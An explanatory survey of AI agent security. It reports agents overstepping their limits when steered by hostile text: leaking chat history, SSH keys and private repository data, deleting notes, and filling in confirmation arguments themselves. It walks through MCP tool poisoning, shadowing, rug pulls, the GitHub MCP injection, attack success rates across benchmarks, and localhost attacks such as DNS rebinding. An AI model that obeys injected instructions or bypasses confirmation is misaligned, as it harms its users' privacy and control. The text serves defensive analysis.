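Tracking influence through an agent is harder than tracking it through a program. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes determining which inputs caused a model's action as an open problem in interpretability, for which current methods give only coarse approximations. A cautious designer could assume that everything in the context influenced every later call, but then an agent that had read one email from a stranger could no longer write to anything the stranger couldn't write to. This restriction would last as long as the email stayed in the context, whereas in the 2016 language the position label recovers when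 the program leaves a branch.

As with Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, the agent could then add Dana's meeting to the calendar only with the equivalent of an endorsement, such as the user's approval or a host rule that accepts nothing but meeting times from colleagues' emails. Research systems such as CaMeL reduce the need for endorsements by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the tool calls.

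### Two definitions for agents

Researchers who write about agents don't agree on which attacks to call confused deputy attacks. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for an authenticated user who lacks a permission that the agent has. They write *R* for the set of permitted accesses, each a pair made up of a source and the resource it may reach. In slightly simplified notation, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and:

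(user, target) ∉ *R*  and  (agent, target) ∈ *R*

In Siu and colleagues' example of a confused deputy attack, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers. They classify an attack by hostile email separately, as indirect prompt injection, which requires that an unauthenticated source caused the action and that the action does not serve the user's task. They call it capability misuse when an agent uses its permissions to do something the task does not call for, such as consulting medical records to suggest a recipe.

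Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, apply the term to the kind of attack that Siu and colleagues exclude. In their experiments, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The system automatically adds the page's title and description to the context, and text hidden in them leads the agent to send secrets from its context to an outside server. They argue that the ambiguity here is about "what the principal intended", whereas in a traditional confused deputy attack it is about which principal the deputy serves. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly describes an authorised agent being put to a use that was not intended.

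Data left the system in 423 of Lan and colleagues' 480 runs, and the agent's final answer looked harmless in 95 percent of the successful attacks. The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by putting the secrets in the context and giving a small model minimal instructions. The results therefore show that such leaks can happen unnoticed, but they are a poor guide to how often such leaks happen in deployed products.

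They seem to overstate the contrast with the traditional case. The web page's author is also a party to the attack, and has no right to send the user's secrets anywhere. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by three facts: the requester lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, and the request causes the deputy to use it. If the page's author counts as the requester, the attack fits this definition regardless of what the user intended. It also fits Hardy's description of a program serving two masters.

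Definitions based only on permissions, by contrast, cover too much. An employee without direct access to the personnel database might ask the agent how many days of leave they have left. If *R* records access to the database as a whole, the formula from Siu and colleagues classifies a correct answer as an attack. Many useful services do things their users cannot do directly. Neither permission-based definition has an equivalent of endorsement to distinguish these services from confused deputies.

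Asking whether an action serves the user's purpose avoids that problem, but somebody has to make that judgement. Siu and colleagues assume ideal functions that make it, and note that language models may be unreliable judges against an adversary. Even a perfect judgement can miss a value attack. In one of their examples, a recipe website tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They consider this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But the rule on sources in their combined formula accepts instructions from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, and buying the ingredients does.

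The choice of definition affects which fix a designer chooses. In the salary case, the agent can run each database query with the employee's own permissions, and the database will reject any that the employee isn't allowed to make, without anyone having to work out what the employee intended. This fix does not stop attacks from a hostile web page or email, because the user is allowed to read the secrets and send messages, so the permission check passes. Such attacks call for limits on where data can go or a record of where instructions came from. When Lan and colleagues restricted the agent to a list of approved domains, all 30 attempted leaks failed. Marking the web content as untrusted had no effect in another 30 runs. An attacker might still get data out through an approved domain, for example by using a redirect on a trusted site.

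A company that checks only for users who exceed their permissions could find no confused deputies and still lose data to a hostile email. If it defends only against hostile text, an employee may be able to get restricted salary data by asking the agent for it.

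## WhatsApp: one tool server steers another

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test that the security company Invariant Labs ran in April 2025. The company connected an AI agent in the code editor Cursor to two MCP servers. One was a trusted server that let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The company had written the other for the test, and its only tool returned a fact of the day. The agent never called that tool, but when the user asked it to send a WhatsApp message, it sent the message to the attacker's number, along with chat history it had read earlier.

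The trivia server had no access to WhatsApp, but the WhatsApp server was logged in to the user's account, and WhatsApp delivered the message because it came from that account. Encryption made no difference, since the attacker was the recipient. Invariant Labs writes that the attack could extract the user's entire chat history "when in context", so the leak was limited to what the agent had already loaded.

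### Poisoned and changing descriptions

The trivia server influenced the agent through its tool's description, which the model had read before the user mentioned WhatsApp. Six days earlier, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had named this technique tool poisoning and reported two tests of it, also in Cursor.

In one test, the agent called a poisoned tool for adding numbers. The tool's description led the agent to read the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and Cursor's MCP settings file. The agent then passed the contents to the tool as an extra argument. Such a settings file typically holds credentials for other MCP servers, so the attacker could have logged in to those servers without further help from the agent, which would be credential theft followed by traditional lateral movement.

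The other test was closer to the WhatsApp case. A trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and a malicious server again offered an addition tool. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the attacker's address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call. Invariant Labs uses the term "shadowing" for cases where one server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool.

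Both sending tools accepted any recipient, so shadowing worked here as a value attack. A separate capability for each contact would have kept the messages from reaching the attacker.

The trivia server also delayed its attack. Some hosts showed users a tool's description when they added a server, but did not notify them if it later changed. The server therefore supplied a harmless description on its first launch and, after the user had approved it, the poisoned one on its second. Invariant Labs calls such a switch a "rug pull" and points out that an attacker could limit it to certain users or a short period, which would make it hard to trace. Software registries have the same problem with packages that turn malicious after people come to rely on them.

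### What the sandbox and the dialog missed

The trivia server only had to send the host a tool description, as every tool server normally does. A sandbox would not have stopped it, because the server did not need to open any of the user's files or contact WhatsApp.

Restricting the malicious server's network access would not have helped either, because the data left through the WhatsApp server, which has to reach WhatsApp to work. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends that each server connect only to approved addresses, and cites an analysis by Docker in which 33 percent of tools allowed unrestricted network access. This helps against a compromised server that sends out data itself or scans a company's internal network.

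Cursor asked the user to confirm the message before sending it. The dialog gave the recipient only as a phone number, which means little to someone who picks contacts by name. The message looked like a short greeting because the chat history in the same field was out of view to the right, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have shown there was more to read. The dialog also didn't show that the phone number came from the trivia server. In the earlier test with the addition tool, even the dialog's extended view left out the part of the argument that contained the SSH key.

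Better dialogs could fix some of this. A host could show every argument in full, look up the recipient in the user's contacts and warn if the number isn't there. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts show users the complete tool descriptions and clearly distinguish the parts meant for people from those meant for the model. But few users would read the descriptions of several dozen tools, and a description that mentions another tool is not necessarily malicious.

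### An attack that needs only a message

Two days after publishing the WhatsApp test, the company added a second experiment with no malicious server. The agent was connected only to the WhatsApp server, and the attacker needed only the user's phone number to send them a message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the result included that message, and the agent then sent the user's WhatsApp contacts to the attacker. This was ordinary indirect prompt injection, and vetting servers would not have prevented it because the user trusted the only server involved.

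Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who ran the experiments, found this version somewhat harder. The text from the first experiment did not work until they adapted it to the data in which it would appear. They suggest that developers may have trained models to give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, and that a result is less prominent in the model's context, but they did not test either explanation. They also give no success rates for the two experiments.

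Other researchers soon repeated the pattern with more sensitive data. In *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a simple weather server led an agent to fetch information from a banking server and send it out.

### How often one tool can steer another

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a real server's tools, gave the model an innocent request and recorded which calls it proposed. An attack succeeded only if the model proposed using a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose, so a call to the poisoned tool itself counted as a failed attack.

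Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5 percent of valid responses on average. The highest success rate was 72.8 percent, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3 percent of the time. More capable models were often easier to steer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' better instruction-following.

The wording of the descriptions mattered a great deal. Older benchmarks place hostile instructions in tool results. When the researchers put those instructions in tool descriptions instead, almost none worked.

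Success rates for tool poisoning depend so much on the test that a single figure would mean little. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 61.8 percent of the time in MCPTox but only 10.31 percent in the main test of *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Shi and colleagues poisoned about 40 percent of the tools in each set, but chose the ones that agents used least. When they poisoned the most important tools instead, the rate rose to 19.59 percent. In MCPTox, by contrast, a language model wrote each poisoned description given the server's full tool list, and people then refined the result.

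In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied malicious tools that the agent does call. Such a tool is presented as preparing the input for a popular tool or checking its output, so the agent runs it just before or just after the popular one. It may do that job properly, but it can also collect data through its arguments, which the researchers call harvesting, or alter the results, which they call polluting. One of their tools was presented as checking locations for an airport finder, and it also requested the user's current address. In another run, a polluting tool replaced Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's.

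The team collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, and tested the 66 that it could run without a paid account or an elaborate set-up. In tests with GPT-4o, the malicious tools inserted themselves into the work of 50 of the 66 (75 percent). They harvested data in 48 cases (72 percent) and polluted it in 45 (68 percent). The team counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack worked in at least one of five rounds, whether the malicious tool ran before or after it, so a single attempt would succeed less often than these percentages suggest.

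Existing defences gave limited protection. In a test on ten of the vulnerable tools, malicious tools were called before their targets in 78 percent of attempts without a defence, and in 60 to 77 percent with one of four defences. Li and colleagues explain that the defences look for output that is out of place, whereas the malicious tools return roughly what the agent expects. For example, a tool that converts an address into the right format has to receive the address, so requesting it looks reasonable.

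### Adding more servers

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests what one compromised server can collect from the others. The compromised server offered a covert logging tool. The agent called this tool unprompted and passed it data from other servers in 90.7 percent of cases across 360 interactions, and the tool captured every banking operation that involved more than one server.

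The researchers describe this as a weakest-link property, meaning that all the data an agent can access is only as confidential as its least secure server allows. This is a reasonable worst-case assumption for a host that lets data move freely between servers. A host that controls those movements can keep data more confidential than that, so a leak is not inevitable. The logging tool would also be easier to detect than the WhatsApp attack, because it relied on the agent sending data to the compromised server, and a host can record those calls.

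A more widely circulated figure, 78.3 percent for an agent with five connected servers, comes from *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026). *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), an article on the news site VentureBeat, credits the figure to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but links to a blog post by another company, Cycode. Unit 42 has published research on MCP, but it covers attacks on sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model.

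Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. When the attacker controlled one server, attacks succeeded 47.8 percent of the time with no other servers connected, 58.4 percent with two servers in total, 67.1 percent with three and 78.3 percent with five. In the five-server configuration, the attack also affected other servers' operations in 72.4 percent of cases. Each additional server plausibly gives an attacker more to exploit. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor estimate for current agents. They also apply only when the user has already connected a hostile server, and don't measure how often that happens.

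Other benchmarks cover more kinds of attack. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested 17 on Claude, OpenAI and Cursor, and server-side attacks had success rates above 75 percent on all three. The newer MCP-SafetyBench includes workflows that span several servers. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that even exactly reproducible results in this field can mislead. If an evaluation defines its outcome partly by the label that marks which cases were attacked, a high success rate partly reflects how the researchers set up the test.

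Most of these studies used models that companies have since replaced. Newer models often resist such instructions better, though how much better varies widely. The host also affects the result. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes tests of seven hosts in November 2025 with four kinds of tool poisoning, including attempts to read sensitive files and to create phishing links. A companion study, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), found Claude Desktop and the programming assistant Cline the most protective and Cursor the least. Even the most protective hosts failed in some scenarios.

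### When nobody asks the user

The user in the WhatsApp test had a chance to refuse, but many hosts provide none by default. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced an ordinary MCP call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and software development kits (SDKs) for building agents. Thirty-two had no approval step in their default settings, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. Seven, including Visual Studio Code and Gemini CLI, asked the user before ordinary calls. Of the remaining two, one decided based on the labels that servers attach to their tools, and the other let a language model decide.

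A server can also ask for confirmation through elicitation, an MCP feature that sends the user a question through the host. This works only if the host supports it, and the server has no way to detect whether the host has already asked. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. They define a destructive tool as one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In the same sample, they found 168 tools that use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the question, 130 of them can still run without an answer from a person. Thirty of these run without any confirmation, and the other 100 accept a confirmation argument that the model can fill in itself.

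Some server developers and some application developers rely on each other to check destructive calls. One server's developer wrote that it skips confirmation because hosts already check such calls, while SDKs commonly leave approval to application developers. When Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7 percent of the pairs had no approval step. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, reduced the share to 47.5 percent.

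The team also tested the consequences with five inexpensive models and four SDKs. The user asked the agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained an instruction to delete another. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the second note. The other four models did so in 479 of 960 runs. On a server that only labelled its deletion tool as destructive, all 180 attempts succeeded. On a server that required a confirmation argument, the models often supplied it themselves, even when the instruction in the list hadn't mentioned it.

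If every host asked the user about each tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the share of unapproved pairs would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But for tools that the extraction software flagged and the researchers judged not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. People who see that many prompts are likely to stop reading them. The calculation also assumes that servers label their tools honestly, but a malicious server could label its tools as harmless.

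Cursor already asked the user for approval in the WhatsApp test, so asking more often would have made no difference. The user needed a dialog that showed what the agent was about to send and to whom.

### When a tool changes after approval

Invariant Labs recommended in 2025 that hosts pin tools by storing a digital fingerprint of each description and checking it before use. The host can then block a changed tool or ask the user to approve it again. *ETDI* (2025), which proposes stronger authentication of tool definitions, explains that hosts missed such changes because they often tied approval to a tool's name and did not recheck the full definition. Microsoft has since recommended that companies keep a central registry of pinned definitions, according to Dhamsania.

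*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight MCP clients and security scanners to see whether they would ask for approval again when a tool began to accept new or broader arguments. It found no evidence that any of them did, although it could not determine the answer for two. Visual Studio Code kept an approval as long as the tool's identifier stayed the same. Vercel's AI SDK could flag any change, but only if a developer turned the check on. Invariant Labs' own scanner, MCP-Scan, pinned a tool's description but not its arguments.

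A tool's arguments can matter as much as its description. Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, had a tool that took a command and a time limit. Its next release also let the agent choose which shell, the program that interprets commands, would run the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was compatible by the usual standard. But a rule a user had written to block an action in one shell might no longer block the same action in another.

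Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public servers to measure how common such changes are and what catching them would require. They found 580 compatible changes to tools' arguments, of which 412 allowed something that the previous version had not. At least 76 added or broadened an argument that could affect what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Two servers accounted for a large share of these, so the sample shows that the problem exists but not how common it is elsewhere.

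They then compared rules for deciding when to ask the user again. Their own rule is to ask if the new version accepts argument values that the approved version would not have allowed. The table shows how many requests each rule would have produced for existing tools.

| When the host asks again | Requests | New description, same arguments | Broader arguments, old calls still valid | New behaviour, same definition |
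|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old calls would stop working | 617 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Arguments allow something new (SchemaCaps) | 645 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Any change to arguments | 1,197 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Any change to arguments or description | 2,004 | Caught | Caught | Missed |

SchemaCaps requires just over half as many requests as pinning all arguments, and still catches the broader ones. But it would have missed the WhatsApp attack, which changed the trivia tool's description and not its arguments. Only the strictest rule in the table catches that switch, and it would also have prompted users about many harmless edits. A host could reduce the burden by showing only the difference between the old and new descriptions, though users would still have to recognise a hostile sentence.

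No form of pinning can detect a server that keeps its definition but changes what it does with the data it receives. If the server is remote, the new behaviour may run entirely on a machine the user cannot inspect. Pinning also fails to catch a description that was already hostile when the user first approved it. It would not have stopped the attack in the second WhatsApp experiment, where the instructions arrived in a message through an unchanged tool.

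### Keeping descriptions and data apart

Hosts can also limit how servers influence each other. Maloyan and Namiot tested attacks that crossed from one server to another. With no restrictions, 61.3 percent of attacks succeeded and agents completed 94.2 percent of their tasks. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced the attack success rate only to 47.2 percent. When the user had to authorise each flow of data between servers, the success rate fell to 31.7 percent and task completion to 87.4 percent. A complete ban on such flows cut the success rate to 8.7 percent, but agents then completed only 61.8 percent of tasks. Many useful requests, like adding Dana's meeting, depend on such a flow.

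Shi and colleagues designed a defence called Tool-Guard to preserve more of the usefulness by checking each proposed call before the host carries it out. A language model judges whether the call is a sensible step towards the user's request, and whether its arguments come from that request or from earlier tool results. This model does not receive the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description cannot influence it directly.

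If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard treats it as possibly influenced by another tool's description. It moves the called tool to a separate list and has the agent plan its next step twice, using one list each time. For example, the agent could then plan with the email tool without seeing the poisoned addition tool's description, and could still send the message the user wanted. Blocking suspicious calls without this separation stopped about as many attacks but left many more tasks unfinished. In one comparison using GPT-4o with no attacks, agents completed 72.16 percent of tasks with the full system and 55.67 percent with the checks alone.

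In the main test with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 10.31 percent to zero. An automated method that repeatedly rewrote the poisoned description to get past the checks succeeded 2.06 percent of the time. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long with Tool-Guard as without it, because it calls the model several times for each step.

Tool-Guard should have a good chance of stopping the first WhatsApp attack, because the attacker's number appeared only in a tool description, which the checks do not accept as a source for arguments. In the second attack, the agent read the number in a message through a legitimate tool, so the number could pass the check on where arguments came from. The defence would then depend on the model detecting that the user had asked to write to someone else.

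## GitHub: one token for public and private repositories

Like the second WhatsApp experiment, an attack on the much more widely used GitHub tools worked without a malicious server. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, showed how a stranger's bug report could lead an agent to publish its user's private data.

GitHub stores a software project's files and their history in a repository, which can be public or private. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue in a public repository, for example to report a bug. A pull request proposes a change to the files, and anyone can read it if the repository is public.

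The researchers used a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to GitHub's official MCP server and placed a hostile issue in the game's repository. The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request in the game's public repository. The pull request revealed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

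| Step | Whose authority | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker files the issue | The attacker's own | Anyone may open an issue in this public repository |
| Agent reads the issue | The user's | The issue is public |
| Agent reads the private repositories | The user's | The user owns them |
| Agent opens the pull request | The user's | The user may propose changes to the game |
| Attacker reads the pull request | None needed | The pull request is public |

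The agent could reach the private data because the server uses the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attacker never held the token and didn't need to know what the private repositories were called, because the agent could find them itself. The Tymshare user, by contrast, had to learn the name of the billing file.

### Why a list of permitted tools passes every call

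Invariant Labs says that the attack used no bug in the server's code and that GitHub could not fix the problem with a server patch alone. The tool descriptions were also accurate, unlike the trivia server's. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything in the attack as "working as designed".

Invariant Labs calls this a toxic agent flow, in which an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to trigger a harmful sequence of tool calls. Each call can be harmless in another context. An agent that fixes bugs needs to read issues, open private files and submit pull requests, so a list of permitted tools would include every tool the attack used. Detecting the attack would require checking which repository each call named and what the agent had already read.

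GitHub has since added two ways to limit the tools an agent sees. In December, GitHub (2025) let users select individual tools, partly to save space in the model's context. The next month, GitHub (2026) made the server hide tools that a classic personal access token, an older type of token, has no permission to use. A user who only wants summaries can leave out the tool that creates pull requests. Doing so would have blocked the route used to leak data in the demonstration. But neither feature checks whether a permitted tool is about to copy private data into a public repository.

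Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking each one. They give no success rate for the attack, which they demonstrated on Claude 4 Opus, now an old model.

### Taking the lethal trifecta apart

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, had worried that users would combine separate MCP servers that together gave a model access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. On the day the demonstration appeared, he wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server offered all three "in a single package".

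In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) defines the trifecta as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data. Removing any one of the three from the demonstration would have stopped the leak, but the user would lose something different in each case.

If the agent had lacked access to private data, the hostile issue could still have misled it into opening a pull request, but it would have had nothing private to include. The user would have lost its help with any task that involved a private repository. Connecting a mailbox to the same host would give the agent access to private data again. The agent could also still propose a harmful change to the game's code, because the trifecta concerns only data theft.

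GitHub's server has a lockdown mode, introduced in December 2025, that removes much of the untrusted content. It shows the agent content from a public repository only if the author has push access, which is permission to change the repository's files directly. In this mode, the server would have returned an error instead of the attacker's issue. But the user had asked about open issues, and the mode would also block useful reports from strangers, which are common on public projects. GitHub's documentation says users may need to turn the mode off for tasks such as sorting issues and detecting spam, provided they have other safeguards.

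Lockdown mode can also block more than intended. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (August 2026) described a test on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server refused to show an issue whose author probably had push access, because it could not look up the author's permissions with the tester's token. In this mode, an agent would be of little use for studying other people's public projects.

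Removing external communication would have kept the private details in the user's own chat window, but the user would have had to submit any bug fix by hand. External communication is also hard to remove completely when a host has other tools. Willison points out that a web request, an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks can carry data to an attacker.

### Should the user have issued a narrower token?

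Some developers blamed the token. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that GitHub offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can restrict to one repository. The attack depended on a token for the whole account, which the commenter considered dangerous to create at all, "let alone give to Claude".

In the demonstration, a token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the agent from accessing the private repositories, whatever the issue contained. Such a token would also have been close to Hardy's remedy, a reference to a single file.

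But a user usually creates the token when connecting the server, before knowing what the agent will need to do. Many tasks also involve several repositories. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, a guide to its automated agents, gives the example of an agent that checks a proposed change against a shared code library and configuration standards, each in its own repository. A token for that job has to cover all of these repositories. If the change is in a public repository and the library is private, the token again lets the agent read private data and publish it.

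Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to the repositories it needs, but warns that token permissions are often too rigid for useful work. Making a new token for each task could help, but people who choose "Always Allow" to skip approval prompts seem unlikely to do it. A narrow token is still worth having for an agent that always works on the same project, because it protects the user's other repositories even if the user approves every call.

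Broad access can also lead to leaks without an attacker. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published openly on GitHub. Coding agents had attached screenshots of unreleased work to changes they submitted for review. The agents had access to internal material and could also publish it.

### Rules that depend on the session

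Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model blocks any call that names a different repository from the one in earlier calls. In the demonstration, this rule would have let the agent read the public issues but stopped it from opening a private repository afterwards. The user could still work on a private repository in a new session without making another token.

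The company sells the product that enforces this rule, and Willison is "deeply suspicious" of guardrail products that claim to catch, say, 95 percent of attacks. The repository rule doesn't have that weakness, because it compares names rather than trying to recognise hostile text. But if it covered only GitHub's tools, it would not stop data from leaving through a mail server. A search across many repositories has no single name to compare, so it would need a separate rule. The shared library example would also fail, even with no attacker involved.

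A more flexible rule came from another commenter in the same Hacker News thread, who suggested that an agent should have at most two elements of the trifecta during one session. Five months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) developed a similar idea, citing Willison's trifecta and a security policy for the Chromium browser as inspirations. According to Meta, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

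- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the system must have another reliable way to validate them. C is broader than the third element of the trifecta because it includes changes such as deleting a file, which can do harm without sending anything out.

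For the GitHub agent, giving up A would mean reading issues only from trusted people, and giving up B would mean staying out of private repositories. Giving up C would mean the agent could draft a pull request, but a person would have to check it before it is published. Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session if the switch breaks the path from hostile input to harmful action. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate when it starts to access internal systems.

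The same switch could work on GitHub. An agent could read and reply to strangers' issues until it opened a private repository. The host would then block all public writing for the rest of the session. Unlike the one-repository rule, this would let the agent consult a private library while investigating a stranger's bug report, but the user would have to review and publish the fix.

Designers still need some judgement to apply the rule. An agent that reads strangers' issues and edits public code clearly has A and C. Whether it also has B depends on whether the public repository counts as a sensitive system, which it surely does if thousands of people install software from it. Meta warns that a person may approve a harmful action blindly, and that the rule does not replace least privilege. An agent with only two of the properties can still have far more access than it needs.

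### What GitHub has changed

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the calls that its remote MCP server makes to public repositories. If a call contains an exposed secret, such as a password or access token, the server blocks it by default, though many users can override the block. This prevents some credential theft, but it would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary and a project name are not credentials. GitHub warned at launch that the feature does not stop leaks of other data.

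According to GitHub's documentation, the scanning now also covers private repositories with the paid Advanced Security service. GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026) announced a model in October that uses context to find secrets. Better secret detection still does not protect the kind of personal information in the demonstration.

The December 2025 release that introduced lockdown mode also made the server remove invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests. This makes it harder to hide an attack from people reading the page. The hostile issue in the demonstration used visible text, so this filter would not have removed it.

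In 2026, GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically in response to events such as a new issue. GitHub acknowledged in *Under the hood* (March 2026) that a misled agent could put stolen secrets in public issues, pull requests or comments. GitHub runs these agents in a separate container with a firewall that limits their internet access, but the firewall cannot block these posts because posting to GitHub is often part of the agent's job.

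In July, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* showed that the 2025 pattern still worked in such a workflow. Levi's team at the security company Noma configured an agent to read an issue when someone assigned it and to reply with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories. A hostile issue in a public repository led it to copy a file from a private one into a public comment. GitHub's guardrails against this failed after the team varied the wording.

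The researchers used their own repositories, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) partly blames the workflow's excessive permissions. That is fair, because an agent in GitHub's system cannot read other private repositories until somebody gives it an additional credential. But once it has one, its GitHub tools can by default read every repository the credential covers, though an administrator can restrict them to the current one. Noma suggested that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported on the case.

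Agentic Workflows can also hide content from an agent based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. According to GitHub's documentation, the default threshold for public repositories admits content from owners, members and collaborators, and merged changes. Private repositories have no default threshold. A maintainer can let a stranger's issue through by adding a designated label, which is a practical form of the endorsement that Rajani and colleagues describe. A workflow that must sort all incoming issues needs a lower threshold, which exposes it to more hostile text.

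This filter controls what the agent reads, but not where private data goes afterwards. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that the system cannot prevent leaks between repositories. The system tracks data from private repositories but does not yet block it from reaching an unauthorised destination.

GitHub's MCP server has begun to label each tool result as public or private and as trusted or untrusted, which is the information such a block would need. According to the labelling code's May documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), issues are always untrusted because an attacker can write them. If a search returns both public and private items, the whole result counts as private, since the agent could copy any part of it together with the rest.

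In the 2025 demonstration, these labels would have shown that the agent had read an untrusted issue and private files before it tried to write to a public repository. That would have been enough to stop the pull request without banning any of the tools. But the labelling code cannot enforce anything itself. According to pkg.go.dev, enforcement belongs to a separate service, so a host that ignores the labels would still send the pull request.

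## Agent services on localhost

In the WhatsApp and GitHub attacks, the attacker had to influence a model through text, but an attacker who can send requests directly to a tool doesn't need the model. Many agents and tool servers allowed this because they ran as network servers on the user's computer and accepted requests from any program that could connect.

These servers usually listen on localhost, the network address that programs on one machine use to reach each other. Other computers cannot connect to it, so developers often assumed that any request came from the user. But the user's web browser also runs on that machine, and it runs code from every site the user visits.

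### Private channels and open ports

A host can connect to a local tool without using the network. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s stdio (standard input and output) transport, the host starts the MCP server as a subprocess, writes messages to its input and reads replies from its output. This channel links only the two processes and has no network address, so a web page cannot connect to it.

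The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) explains that an HTTP server runs as an independent process that can serve several clients. It listens on a port, a numbered entry point to the machine. HTTP suits a server that several hosts share, or a tool that the user controls through a web page, since a page cannot start a program and write to its input. Some tools use WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time.

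The operating system generally lets a local process running under any user account connect to a localhost port, so the server has to identify each client itself. A firewall that blocks incoming traffic doesn't stop connections from the browser, because they originate on the same machine.

A browser's same-origin policy generally stops a page from reading responses from a different origin, which is the combination of protocol, host name and port. The page can still send many kinds of request to other origins, which is enough for cross-site request forgery. WebSockets have less protection. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the browser reports the page's origin when it opens a WebSocket but does not apply the same-origin policy to the response. Unless the server checks the origin, the page can exchange messages with it.

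DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin policy for ordinary requests. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates host names into numeric addresses, and the owner of a name controls which address it translates to. An attacker points a name at their own web server, waits for the victim's browser to load a page from it, and then points the same name at the victim's machine. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read the server's responses. The local server can detect the attack by checking the Host header of each request, which contains the attacker's host name.

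It is unclear how many computers are exposed. Pluto Security, which monitors companies' MCP servers, reported in August 2026 that the median organisation ran 288 different MCP servers. Of the computers with at least one MCP server, 57 percent ran a local process. These figures come from the company's own telemetry and don't separate servers that use stdio from those that listen on a port.

### MCP Inspector

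MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers. It consists of a web page and a proxy, which is a local program that passes messages between the page and the server being tested. The proxy can also start that server, using a command that the page supplies.

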